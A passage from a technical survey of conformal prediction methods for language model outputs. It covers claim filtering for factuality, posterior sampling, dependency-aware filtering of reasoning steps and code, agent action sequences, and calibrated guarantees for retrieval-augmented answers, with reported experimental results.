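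Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a less strict version, in which the user chooses a fraction a and a response counts as correct if at least that share of its remaining claims is true. In the five-claim response above, 75 percent of the top four claims are true, which would satisfy a = 0.7. But only 67 percent of the top three are true, and the method requires every stricter cutoff to succeed as well, so the response's threshold stays at 0.55. With a = 0.6, the complete response passes. Mohri and Hashimoto tried values of a from 0.7 to 0.9 and found that this version deleted only slightly fewer claims.

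As with abstention, empty responses count as correct, so the error rate can be low because the system returns little text. If 30 percent of responses are empty and the overall error rate is 10 percent, about 14 percent (0.1/0.7) of the non-empty responses contain errors.

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested a system that searches Wikipedia before it answers. They used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on questions that people had typed into Google, and aimed for 95 percent of responses to contain no unsupported claims. Only 17 percent of responses kept any claims after filtering, and 89 percent of these were fully supported, compared with 65 percent of the unfiltered responses. The system exceeded its target only because empty responses count as successes, which brings the total to about 98 percent. These percentages are rough because each dataset had only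 60 questions.

A response can also keep some claims and still be of little use. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines this problem for answers based on retrieved documents. Obvious facts count as much as surprising ones toward the guarantee, and they may get higher confidence scores. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt for GPT-4, for example, reserves the top score for facts such as the earth being round and gives the lowest to obscure ones, such as the birthdays of little-known people. A filter based on these scores may therefore keep mostly what the reader already knows.

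### The 2024 experiments with GPT-4

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the responses, split them into claims and merge the claims that remained after filtering. They took 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for short biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (math problems, with solution steps serving as claims).

They labeled every claim themselves, checking facts with Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies. They counted subjective statements as true and unverifiable ones as false.

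To test the guarantee, they split each dataset in half 1,000 times, each time calibrating on 25 responses and measuring correctness on the other 25. Average correctness closely matched the target, but correctness varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from the small test sets. Even with unlimited test data, though, the standard deviation would be about 8 points, based on the Beta distribution for 25 calibration cases and α = 0.2.

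They also compared five ways of scoring claims:

- Random scores served as a baseline.
- Order scores ranked earlier claims in the response above later ones.
- GPT-4 confidence scores came from asking the model to rate each claim from 0 to 1.
- Frequency scores came from five additional responses to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or was unrelated, and its confidence ratings broke ties.
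- Oracle scores used the true labels, which a real system would not have, to show the best possible result.

All five scoring methods give valid error rates but differ in how many true claims they delete. GPT-4 confidence and frequency both offered reasonable trade-offs, and frequency did especially well. The table shows approximate figures for frequency scores. Each test calibrated on all responses but one, then filtered that one.

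| Dataset | Entirely correct before filtering | Entirely correct after filtering | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | Half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | A quarter |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | A tenth |

A stricter cutoff raised correctness on MATH to 95 percent and still kept most of the claims. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the error rates are specific to the GPT-4 of that time. They still show that how much a filter must remove depends on how errors are distributed. Most of the biographies contained at least one false claim, so the filter had to shorten most of them.

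On FActScore with α = 0.2, most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the deletions were not confined to the hard ones. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried replacing each score with the claim's rank within its response. This deletes a similar share of every response, which makes the results more predictable, but it deleted slightly more claims overall. Ranks discard information about which responses are more doubtful than others. Later work trains scorers to keep more claims or adapts the filter to the prompt, as in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026).

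One MATH problem asked for the value of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 correctly reduced the first and last terms to i but gave the middle term as i instead of −i, so its total was 3i. The filter removed the wrong step and the wrong total, leaving i + i⁻²⁵ + i. A student could finish the calculation from there, but the filtered response doesn't include a final answer.

### When the remaining text is incoherent or unhelpful

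Deleting individual claims can make a text confusing or misleading even when everything left is true. GPT-4's biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar mentioned that he had polio as a child. The filter deleted this but kept a statement that he pursued sports "despite his condition", leaving the condition unexplained. For the name John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people and noted that it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. Even if its claims about him are all true, the reader no longer learns that the name is ambiguous.

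Merging the claims is meant to make the text fluent again, but it can introduce errors that calibration does not count, because the judge labels the separate claims, not the merged text. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing users the list of claims alongside the text. The problem is worse when claims depend on each other, as in a mathematical argument. For such arguments, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) filters connected steps together.

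Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, avoid editing altogether. They calibrate which complete responses the system may return:

1. The model writes 20 responses to the prompt.
2. A scorer rates each claim on the assumption that the claims before it are correct. The product of these ratings is the response's score.
3. The system discards every response with a score below a threshold τ.
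4. It picks one of the remaining responses at random, or abstains. The option to abstain has a fixed weight β in this draw.

This approximates sampling from the model on the condition that the response scores at least τ, which is the "posterior" of the title. With β = 0.1, the probability of abstaining is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × share of responses that pass).

The probability of abstaining is 10 percent if all 20 responses pass, 18 percent if ten pass, 69 percent if one passes and 100 percent if none do. The system therefore abstains more often on prompts where the model rarely writes a high-scoring response.

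Calibration uses conformal risk control, where the loss for each prompt is the probability that the system returns a response with a false claim. A higher τ can increase this loss, so Emmenegger and colleagues use the repair described earlier and assign each prompt its highest loss at τ or above. They report that this made the results only slightly more conservative. The guarantee is marginal and applies to a response drawn from the 20 samples. If a system keeps sampling until a response passes, the guarantee holds only in the limit of many samples per calibration prompt.

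They compared their method with claim filtering on 682 biography prompts from FActScore and 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the responses, GPT-4o scored them, and GPT-5.4 labeled the claims and rated the results. Both methods met their error targets.

On MATH, filtering produced many incomplete solutions at targets of 60 percent and above. A solution counted as complete if it reached the correct final answer. Posterior sampling lost fewer complete solutions as the target rose, and the share of complete solutions increased among the problems on which it did not abstain.

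The results for biographies were mixed. When posterior sampling returned a biography, GPT-5.4 rated it higher than a filtered one at strict targets, mainly for completeness and helpfulness. It rated the text from both methods as fluent, even though this version of the filter had no merging step. The experiment supports the complaint that filtered biographies are unhelpful more than the complaint that they are incoherent. When the ratings included abstentions, posterior sampling scored below filtering, because GPT-5.4 rated a heavily cut biography higher than none. People might rate these outcomes differently, but the study had no human raters.

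The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly less likely to be entirely true than the non-empty filtered ones. Emmenegger and colleagues attribute this to the limits of the model, since the system can only choose among responses the model can write. Another part of the explanation is probably that the error rate counts abstentions as error-free. Posterior sampling often abstains on hard prompts, and each abstention allows more errors among the biographies it does return for the same overall error rate.

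Calibrating posterior sampling also requires labels for all 20 responses to each prompt. In the biography experiment, this meant labeling more than 12,000 responses, which is practical only with an automatic judge.

The better method depends on whether part of an answer is useful. Posterior sampling can give a correct answer only if at least one sampled response is entirely correct, so the sampling floor again limits how often it can help. If all 20 sampled biographies of a little-known person contain an error, filtering may still keep the true parts, while posterior sampling has to abstain or return a biography with an error. For a math problem, half a solution may be of little use, so complete solutions to fewer problems can be better than partial solutions to more.

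## Reasoning steps and programs, whose parts depend on each other

Claim filtering relies on a judge who can label each claim separately. This suits biographies, because a person's birthplace and profession are separate facts, but in a calculation each step uses the results of earlier ones.

Take a jacket that costs $80, with 25 percent off and 10 percent sales tax on the reduced price. A model answers in three steps:

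1. The sale price is 80 × 0.75 = $60.
2. The tax is 60 × 0.10 = $6.
3. The total is 60 + 6 = $66.

If these steps have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and the cutoff is 0.7, the filter deletes step 2. Both remaining steps are true, but they no longer show where the $6 in the last one comes from.

A wrong step does more damage. If the model had used a tax rate of 1 percent, step 2 would give $0.60 and step 3 would give 60 + 0.60 = $60.60. A judge who checks one step at a time could accept step 3 because its arithmetic is right. The filter would then delete the mistake but return the wrong total it caused.

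### Keeping a step only with the steps it rests on

In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues change the definition of a correct response. A sequence of steps is coherently factual if each step is deducible from the steps before it, the question and accepted knowledge. They leave "deducible" undefined because what counts as deducible depends on the reader and the problem. For example, a solution can usually assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the problem is to prove it. Whether $66 still follows without step 2 depends on how much arithmetic the annotator expects readers to do in their heads.

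The method represents a response as a deducibility graph, with a node for each step and an arrow from each step to the steps that use it. In the jacket example, arrows run from step 1 to steps 2 and 3, and from step 2 to step 3. A step's ancestors are all the steps that lead to it, directly or through others. GPT-4o generates the graph. The graph shows which steps each step depends on, but not which steps are false.

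The filter then works on groups of steps:

1. It gives each step a risk score, which is high if the step rarely appears in five other responses to the same question.
2. For each risk level, it selects the steps at or below that level and removes any step with a missing ancestor.
3. For each calibration response, the developer records the lowest risk level at which the selected steps are not coherently factual.
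4. Split conformal prediction turns these levels into a threshold.
5. For a new response, the system returns the largest selection below the threshold.

The three jacket steps have risk scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2. A risk level of 0.2 first selects steps 1 and 3, but step 3 then drops out because it depends on step 2, which is missing. At 0.5 all three steps stay, so the system never considers steps 1 and 3 without step 2.

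A variant averages each step's risk with the median risk of the steps that follow from it. This lowers the risk of step 2 from 0.5 to 0.35, because the total that depends on it has a lower risk. The variant kept more steps than the plain score at strict error targets.

If annotators judge the selected groups of steps directly, the guarantee that at least 1−α of responses are coherently factual requires only exchangeability, even if the graphs are poor. To save work, annotators can instead label each step once, assuming that its ancestors are true, and use the graph to work out which groups are correct. Errors in the graph can then make these labels wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated with labels derived this way and tested against direct judgments of whole groups. The error rates still met their targets on MATH, a set of competition problems that Mohri and Hashimoto had also used.

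On those problems, the method made 90 percent of responses coherently factual while keeping close to 80 percent of the steps. When it made 85 percent of responses coherently factual, it kept nearly 90 percent of the steps. The original claim filter missed its targets under the stricter definition. Deleting unsupported steps after running that filter fixed the gaps but overshot the target by removing more than necessary. Treating every step as dependent on all earlier ones also kept fewer steps at most error rates.

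The stricter filter did not make solutions more complete. At α = 0.1, 64 percent of the error-free responses contained the correct final answer with both the stricter and the original filter. But the stricter filter's output was a better starting point for GPT. When GPT completed the filtered solutions at α = 0.05, its error rate was 10 percent with the stricter filter and 26 percent with the original, compared with 28 percent without any filtered solution. At α = 0.1, the error rates were 11 percent with the stricter filter and 17 percent with the original.

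GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions, where they are most needed. For biographies, its graphs were nonsensical and contained cycles, so the method is of little use for text without a logical order.

### Keeping the beginning of a reasoning trace

A simpler rule keeps every step before the first doubtful one. Each step can depend only on earlier steps, so the kept steps include everything they depend on, and no dependency graph is needed. But one doubtful step also removes any later correct steps that don't depend on it.

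*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) calibrates this rule in a method called CROP. A scorer gives each step a risk, and CROP returns the longest prefix, or beginning of the trace, in which no step's risk exceeds a threshold. CROP uses conformal risk control, as in conformal abstention, to pick the highest threshold at which few enough calibration traces have an error in their prefix. Raising the threshold never shortens a prefix, so the loss never decreases, as conformal risk control requires.

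In one of the paper's examples, a model had to calculate the chance of drawing a water card after a boy with 90 Pokémon cards loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The model correctly calculated that 32 water cards remained, but it did not subtract the lost cards from the total and got 104 instead of 90 − 8 + 14 = 96. That step had a risk of 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the two steps before it. The last four steps, which lead to a final answer of 31 percent, all had risks below 0.05, so a filter applying the same threshold to each step separately would have kept them, including the wrong answer. A model that continued from those first two steps reached the correct answer, 33 percent.

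CROP requires exchangeable traces but allows any dependence between the steps within a trace. It takes the step labels as given, whether they come from people, a program or another language model, so its guarantee limits labeled errors in the prefix. The guarantee does not cover the final answer. It holds on average over all traces, so if 20 percent of them contain an error, CROP can include the error in a quarter of those and still meet a target of α = 0.05.

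Cheung and colleagues compared CROP with a system that keeps either the whole trace or none of it, using 2,819 traces from arithmetic exercises and GSM8K, a set of school word problems. At α = 0.05, CROP kept 97 percent of the steps in arithmetic and 82 percent on GSM8K, while the other system kept 96 and 78 percent. The difference on GSM8K is within the reported uncertainty.

They also gave the prefixes to four models to complete. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this produced more correct answers than giving the model the question alone, the full trace or the output of the all-or-nothing system. Accuracy in those five was 1 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, and in the other three it was about 1 point lower. Among traces with errors, a prefix that stopped before the first error raised accuracy by about 6 points over the question alone, while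 a prefix that included an error lowered it by 20 points.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, check scientific text while the model is writing it. Their system scores each new step for violations of physical laws. If the score is too high, it discards the step and has the model continue from the steps that passed. The system also builds a dependency graph. The proof of coverage assumes that this graph is a deterministic function of the prompt and the response, so adding the graphs to exchangeable cases leaves them exchangeable. The calibration responses must also come from the same checking and rewriting process, because a stricter check would produce different text.

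Mo and colleagues report 50.1 percent accuracy on PhyX, a set of physics problems, compared with 45.8 percent for GPT-4, though elsewhere they give GPT-4's accuracy as 43.5 percent. A version of their system without the scientific checks scored higher, at 52.4 percent. These results are weak evidence that the checks help.

### Programs with holes

Code has an explicit structure that a computer must work out before running the program. An abstract syntax tree represents this structure as nested units. In the tree for the Python expression `sum(prices) / len(items)`, the top node is the division, its two branches are `sum(prices)` and `len(items)`, and the leaves are the names `sum`, `prices`, `len` and `items`.

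Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code*, replace uncertain parts of a program with holes, written `??`. The partial program `sum(prices) / ??` stands for every program made by filling the hole, so a single line describes an infinite prediction set without listing its members. Deleting claims from a text avoids such a list in the same way.

Each hole must replace a whole branch, or subtree, of the program's syntax tree. Deleting arbitrary tokens from `print([1, 2, 3])` could leave `print([??`, with unmatched brackets. Removing subtrees gives readable results such as `print([??])` or `print(??)`. The method also limits the number of holes, since `print([??, ??, ??])` is harder to read than `print([??])`.

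To decide where the holes go, the method uses the negative logarithm of each leaf's probability as its uncertainty. These are invented values for the earlier expression, leaving out the division sign:

| Leaf | Probability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| `sum` | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `prices` | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| `len` | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `items` | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The total is 0.86. A hole adds nothing to the total, because the set includes every way of filling it. For a given limit τ, the method removes only as much code as needed to bring the total down to τ or less. With τ = 0.2, removing `items` is enough and leaves `sum(prices) / len(??)`. With τ = 0.1, the method must also remove `len`, and since both names belong to one branch, the result is `sum(prices) / ??`.

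A single optimization finds the holes for a list of limits. It requires code removed at one limit to stay removed at every lower limit, so that the prediction sets are nested. Calibration then selects the highest limit at which few enough reference programs fall outside their prediction sets. This gives a calibration-conditional guarantee that a programmer could fill the holes in at least a fraction 1−α of new partial programs to obtain the reference program.

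Here is a database query from their experiments, with the table abbreviations changed. The model that wrote it should have counted car models made in the United States:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS c
JOIN car_makers AS m ON c.countryid = m.country
WHERE c.countryname = "usa"
```

The query never looks at the table of models, so it counts car makers. The method turned it into this partial program:

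```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM countries AS c
JOIN ?? ON ??
WHERE c.countryname = "usa"
```

A programmer can get the reference query by putting the original condition in the second hole and adding the missing table after it. The code outside the holes needs no changes.

Khakhar and colleagues tested the method on SQL database queries written by the model PICARD and on Python programs written by Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.01, it removed about 45 percent of the syntax tree for SQL and 55 percent for Python. A simpler method that removed the least likely node at each step cut 55 percent for SQL and 65 percent for Python. Both methods reached their coverage targets.

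Raising coverage to 85 percent meant removing around half of each program on average, which is a lot given that the models' first answers already matched the reference about 70 percent of the time for SQL and 74 percent for Python. The holes must often have replaced correct code, probably because token probabilities are a poor guide to where the mistakes are. Still, returning several of the model's most likely programs without holes raised coverage only slightly, so it would not have reached the target. Allowing more than one hole made little difference.

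### Matching a reference or passing tests

In these experiments, a partial program counts as correct only if all its remaining code appears in the reference program. A solution that names a variable `n` where the reference has `count` therefore counts as wrong, even though both do the same thing. These false errors cause larger holes after calibration.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation*, use tests instead. For each calibration task, their method, RisCoSet, samples additional programs from the model and runs them on test cases. It counts every program that passes as correct, and a partial program succeeds if it can be completed into at least one of them. Calibration uses Learn then Test, so the sets no longer have to be nested, which gives the method more freedom in placing the holes.

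Running tests on many programs takes a lot of computation. RisCoSet can skip the tests for programs in which the model is very confident and accept them as correct, at a chosen rate of labeling errors. Xu and colleagues report removing up to 24.5 percent less code than the earlier method at the same error rate. They also multiply the binomial p-value by e, about 2.7, which is unnecessary when each case is either an error or not, so the holes left by the removed code may still be larger than they need to be.

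A program can pass its tests and still be wrong if the tests don't expose the error. For example, two database queries with the conditions `year > 2014` and `year >= 2014` return the same table if no row has the year 2014. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how such matches affect a system that writes 50 queries per question and groups those that return the same result. The system answers with a query from the largest group, or abstains if that group is too small.

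They calibrated the system at α = 0.1, using the single database that comes with the benchmark to decide which answers were correct. Checking the same answers on several databases raised the measured error rate by 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points, depending on the model and how the data were split. Two SQL experts then judged the answers from two of the models without seeing either set of labels. By their count, the systems gave wrong answers to 20.0 and 17.2 percent of questions.

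Stricter tests, which ran the queries on several databases, still often disagreed with the experts. The experts considered only about 37 percent of the failing answers wrong, as well as 15 to 18 percent of the passing ones. Some questions were ambiguous, and Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5 percent of the questions had a defective reference query. These tests compare a query's results with those of the reference, so a correct query fails if the reference is wrong. Tests with independently checked outputs avoid that problem, though they may not cover every case.

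The test for correctness can also be very weak. *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds* (Kaur, McPheat and colleagues, 2025) applied the sampling algorithm of Quach and colleagues to logic programs. Llama-3.1-8B translated descriptions of where objects stand into facts and rules, and a solver called clingo derived the relation between two of the objects. The admission function accepted any program that clingo could parse, whether or not the derived relation was right.

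The guarantee therefore covers only grammar. Given "U is positioned above N and to the right", the model wrote `top("U", "N")`, which parses but leaves out "to the right". A guarantee of correct grammar is also unnecessary, because clingo can check each new program directly. Calibration is useful for properties that the system cannot check when it runs, such as whether the translation is faithful.

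On problems with one reasoning step, accuracy rose from 45 percent with the comparison system to 80 percent with the conformal version. Part of the gain may come from sampling, since the conformal version could sample several programs per problem while the comparison system wrote only one. When the conformal version was calibrated on problems with one to five steps, its accuracy was 65 percent at five steps and close to zero at fifteen. When it was calibrated only on one-step problems, accuracy at five steps was 50 percent, but Kaur and colleagues also changed the examples in the prompt, so the calibration set may not be the only cause of the drop.

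### Sequences of actions

An agent that searches, edits files and runs commands also produces a chain of dependent steps. One way to limit the error rate of a ten-step task to α = 0.1 is to allow each step an error rate of 0.01. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses this Bonferroni bound as its baseline because it is valid however the errors depend on each other. But the steps share inputs and a model, so their errors tend to occur together. If all ten steps fail on the same 1 percent of tasks, the true error rate for the whole task is 1 percent rather than the allowed 10 percent, and the prediction sets are larger than necessary.

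The bound also assumes that each step meets its own error rate, which is hard to ensure because the agent's earlier decisions determine what it faces later. A file search that returns the wrong file creates a situation that may never occur in the calibration data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that calibrating single steps better does not guarantee that the whole sequence is calibrated. A similar concern arises within a single SQL query. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) uses conformal prediction to detect points where a query may branch off in the wrong direction, and allows for versions of the method that do not require exchangeability.

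The alternative is to treat the complete sequence as one calibration case, as KnowNo does for robot plans. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) does this when translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. It builds each calibration sequence by choosing the correct response at every step. When the system is in use and a prediction set contains several responses, something must still pick the correct one, or the later prompts will no longer follow the correct sequence. Calibrating on sequences also takes more labeling per case. A hundred runs of ten steps may need a thousand labels but provide only a hundred calibration cases.

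## Guarantees for answers based on retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection for passages related to a prompt and gives them to the model along with the prompt. The model can then answer from these passages instead of relying only on what it learned in training.

A system that answers from retrieved documents can fail because the search misses the passage containing the answer, or because the model misreads or ignores a passage that the search found. Checking the answer against the retrieved text can reveal a misreading, but it can't recover a passage that the search missed.

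### One error budget for the search and one for the answer

Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, calibrate the two steps separately:

1. Each calibration question comes with its most relevant passage. How well these passages match their questions determines a conformal threshold, and for a new question the system keeps every passage that matches at least that well.
2. For each passage it keeps, the model writes 30 answers. The system groups them by meaning and uses each group's share of the 30 as its confidence. Another conformal threshold, calibrated with the most relevant passage in the prompt, decides which groups to keep.
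3. The final set combines the answers from all the passages and merges duplicates.

Suppose the developer allows an error rate of 5 percent for each step. The final set contains a correct answer whenever the system keeps the relevant passage and also keeps a correct answer based on it. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of these steps fails is no more than the sum of their error rates:

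P(either step fails) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

Coverage is therefore at least 90 percent. The bound allows for the worst case, in which the two failures never happen on the same question. If they were independent, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, only slightly below 10 percent. The bound is conservative mainly because a failed search doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. The model may still produce the right answer from what it learned in training or from another passage. Li, Lee and colleagues found that coverage met its target on average when they counted only answers based on the annotated passage, and was usually above the target when they counted answers from all passages.

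The two error rates need not be equal. A developer could allow 2 percent for the search and 8 percent for the answer with the same guarantee. Li, Lee and colleagues look for the split that gives the smallest sets, using separate questions so that the choice does not affect calibration. With GPT-3.5 and a 90 percent target, this reduced the average set from 10.3 to 8.9 distinct answers on biomedical questions but made almost no difference on TriviaQA (5.8 and 5.9).

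These sets are large because every additional passage can add wrong answers. When asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland, the system returned five names. They included the correct answer, James Mason, but also Lady Gaga, who starred in a later version, and Garland herself.

Li, Lee and colleagues also left out the hardest questions, testing only those for which the top 20 passages included the relevant one and the model's 30 answers included a correct one. Their guarantee assumes both conditions, so it has the same limitation as ConU's. They suggest retrieving more passages and adding "I do not know" to the set when the model cannot answer.

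Other methods calibrate only the search. *CONFLARE* (2024) measures the search's uncertainty, since the model may lack the information it needs if the search misses it. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026), Geissler, Carella and colleagues use conformal prediction to keep only passages that probably come from the correct source. This improved answer quality by up to 6 percent on some datasets, but they warn that the guarantee does not hold in general, because whether the data are exchangeable depends on how the retriever is set up.

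### A bound on average quality

*C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel et al., 2024) bounds the average difference between generated text and a reference. The developer first chooses a configuration, including how many items to retrieve and how many responses to generate. The loss for each prompt is 1 minus the ROUGE-L score of the best response. The method uses the calibration losses to calculate an upper limit on the true average loss, which holds with probability at least 1−δ. For example, if the average loss on 1,000 calibration prompts is 0.40 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.43. A developer with a target loss can instead use Learn then Test to find configurations that meet it.

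The retrieved items here are worked examples, each pairing a similar input with its correct output, rather than passages that contain the answer. In tests with Llama-2-7B on four writing tasks, the measured losses stayed within the limits and close to them. Retrieving more examples lowered the limits. Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers the limit with high probability, but only for a simplified one-layer model and a retriever that is better than chance, so the experiments are better evidence for full-sized models.

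A limit on average loss guarantees little about any single answer. An average of 0.43 could come from many mediocre responses or from a mix of excellent and useless ones. In addition, ROUGE-L measures shared wording rather than accuracy.

### Filtering claims with the retrieved text

Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, apply claim filtering to RAG and use the retrieved passages to score the claims. For a question x, a claim c and retrieved passages d₁ to d_m, the score is

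R(c) = max( 0, maxⱼ sim(x, dⱼ) × sim(c, dⱼ) ),

where sim is the similarity between numerical representations of two texts. A claim scores well if it resembles a passage that also resembles the question. Suppose one passage has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.7 to the claim, while another has 0.5 and 0.9. The products are 0.56 and 0.45, so the claim scores 0.56.

The score takes little compute because it needs no additional calls to a language model, and filtering with it kept up to 60 percent more claims than filters that did not use the retrieved text. But a claim can closely resemble a passage that contradicts it, as when the claim is "She was born in 1950" and the passage gives the year as 1951. Calibration accounts for such mistakes by raising the cutoff, which also removes more true claims.

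Feng and colleagues avoid manual labeling by having a language model label the calibration claims, using the reference answer and the retrieved passages. The guarantee assumes that these labels are correct. The method can also set a separate threshold for each group of questions, such as those on one medical topic, so that the error-rate guarantee holds within each group.

The guarantee's meaning depends on how the judge treats the retrieved text. Suppose a shop's website still says that customers have 60 days to return a product, but the shop has since changed this to 30. If the judge checks only whether the retrieved text supports a claim, "you have 60 days" counts as correct, and a true claim that the page doesn't mention counts as an error. A 95 percent guarantee can therefore hold exactly while the system repeats every mistake in its documents. A judge who also sees a reliable reference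 answer, as in Feng and colleagues' method, can catch some of these mistakes during calibration.

The claim filter in *CiteGuard* limits the share of unsupported claims among those the system accepts, instead of requiring every claim in a response to be supported. On Natural Questions and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, it reduced this share from 28–31 percent to below 10 percent and kept 86–92 percent of the supported claims. This target suits someone who checks many separate citations.

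### Evidence for and against a claim

Retrieved passages can contradict each other, and a score based on the best match does not show when they do. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that returns two sets of passages for each claim, one that supports it and one that refutes it. In one example, the claim is that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625 cases and another gives 40,627. The method puts the first in the support set and the second in the refutation set.

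An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies or contradicts another, scores each passage. For each calibration claim, the method records the best score among the passages that annotators marked as supporting it, and uses these scores to set the usual conformal threshold for the support set. The refutation set has its own threshold. If at least one retrieved passage supports the claim, the support set contains such a passage with probability at least 1−α, and the same holds for refutation. When both kinds of evidence are present, both sets contain a valid passage with probability at least 1−2α, by the union bound.

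Jenkins and Cardei calibrated on 2,000 claims and tested on another 2,000 from VitaminC, a dataset built from conflicting versions of Wikipedia paragraphs. At α = 0.1, coverage was 92 percent for support and 93 percent for refutation. Both sets succeeded for 84 percent of the claims with evidence on both sides, above the guaranteed 80 percent. The support sets averaged 3.3 passages, of which a little under half supported the claim. With a weaker entailment model, the average doubled to 6.7 passages, but coverage fell only to 88 percent.

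A reader who wants every supporting passage, for example to audit an answer, needs calibration that uses the worst score among the supporting passages instead of the best. This change raised the share of claims with all their supporting passages in the set from 46 to 92 percent, but it also increased the average set size to 8.3 passages.

Coverage was lower on FEVER, even with calibration claims from the same dataset. It reached 83 percent for support and 82 percent for refutation, below the target of 90 percent. Jenkins and Cardei attribute the support shortfall to differences between Wikipedia pages. Shuffling the claims raised coverage to 89 percent for support but only to 84 percent for refutation, so the calibration and test claims may still have differed in other ways.

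The system also labels each claim as supported, refuted or undecided, but the guarantee does not cover these labels. On FEVER, the labels were correct 80 percent of the time, about the same as when using only the passage with the strongest score. A version that calibrated only support was correct 58 percent of the time because it could never label a claim as refuted.

In a small test of a complete system, the model Qwen2.5-7B answered 60 questions using passages from a keyword search. Its answers contained 194 claims, and the search found evidence for or against only 52 of them. For 176 claims, it found no supporting passage, often because the "claim" was only a remark that information was missing. The system still judged 55 percent of these 176 claims to be supported. The evidence sets worked as intended when the search found relevant evidence. The support set included supporting evidence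 for 17 of 18 claims, and the refutation set included refuting evidence for 35 of 36.

### When an agent decides what to search for

Some questions need more than one search. To find where a film's director was born, for example, a system may first have to look up the director's name. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies Feng and colleagues' claim filter to such questions. Rehman and Yeh go further by letting the model decide after each search whether to write another query or stop, with a limit of three searches.

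Calibration begins only after the agent has finished searching and the model has written its answer. It sets the cutoff for removing claims but doesn't control when the agent stops searching, and the agent may stop before it has found enough evidence. As with reasoning traces, each calibration case is a complete run, so the searches within it may depend on each other.

The claim score changes slightly because each passage keeps its similarity to the query that first found it, which may differ from the original question. In the film example, a passage about the director's childhood may have little in common with a question that mentions only the film. Comparing the passage with the query "Where was she born?", with the director's name in place of "she", gives the claims based on it a fairer score.

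The 17 percent of non-empty answers reported earlier for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions was the lowest of six results, from two models on three datasets, at the 95 percent target. The same model kept at least one claim in 51 percent of its TriviaQA responses, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 60 percent. Across all six results, 89 to 95.6 percent of the non-empty responses were fully supported.

Part of the loss probably comes from the small calibration sets. With 30 calibration questions and a 95 percent target, the cutoff is the highest score of any unsupported claim in the 30 responses. One unsupported claim with an unusually high score can cause every claim to be removed from most new responses. The experiments did not compare the agent with a fixed search procedure under the same conditions, so they do not show whether the agent's choices help.

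### Usefulness when the search always succeeds

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues remove search failures from the experiment by assuming an oracle retriever, which always supplies a text sufficient to answer the question. For biographies from FActScore, this text is the person's Wikipedia page. For Natural Questions, it is a long answer selected by annotators, and for MATH, it is background knowledge written by GPT-5 nano.

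These texts improved the unfiltered answers of several families of open models. With a reference, Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as the much larger GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is still unclear how much of this benefit remains after filtering.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so Chen and colleagues measure usefulness separately. They report the share of responses that keep at least one claim and the share of those that are entirely factual. They also measure sufficient correctness, which is whether a response contains enough correct information to answer the question. A conditional version counts only questions whose unfiltered response was sufficient, which separates the harm done by filtering from the shortcomings of the original answers. If 80 percent of responses are sufficient before filtering and 40 percent afterwards, with none becoming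 sufficient through filtering, the conditional figure is 50 percent.

At high factuality targets, the filters kept few true claims and often returned nothing, even though the model had the information it needed. To fix this, the scores have to separate true claims from false ones more clearly or the user has to accept a higher α, since better retrieval alone would not be enough.

Giving the scorer the reference text helped it keep more true claims. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no judgments, and averaging several ratings also helped. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a larger model helped consistently. As a scorer, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers as well as the one with 32 billion.

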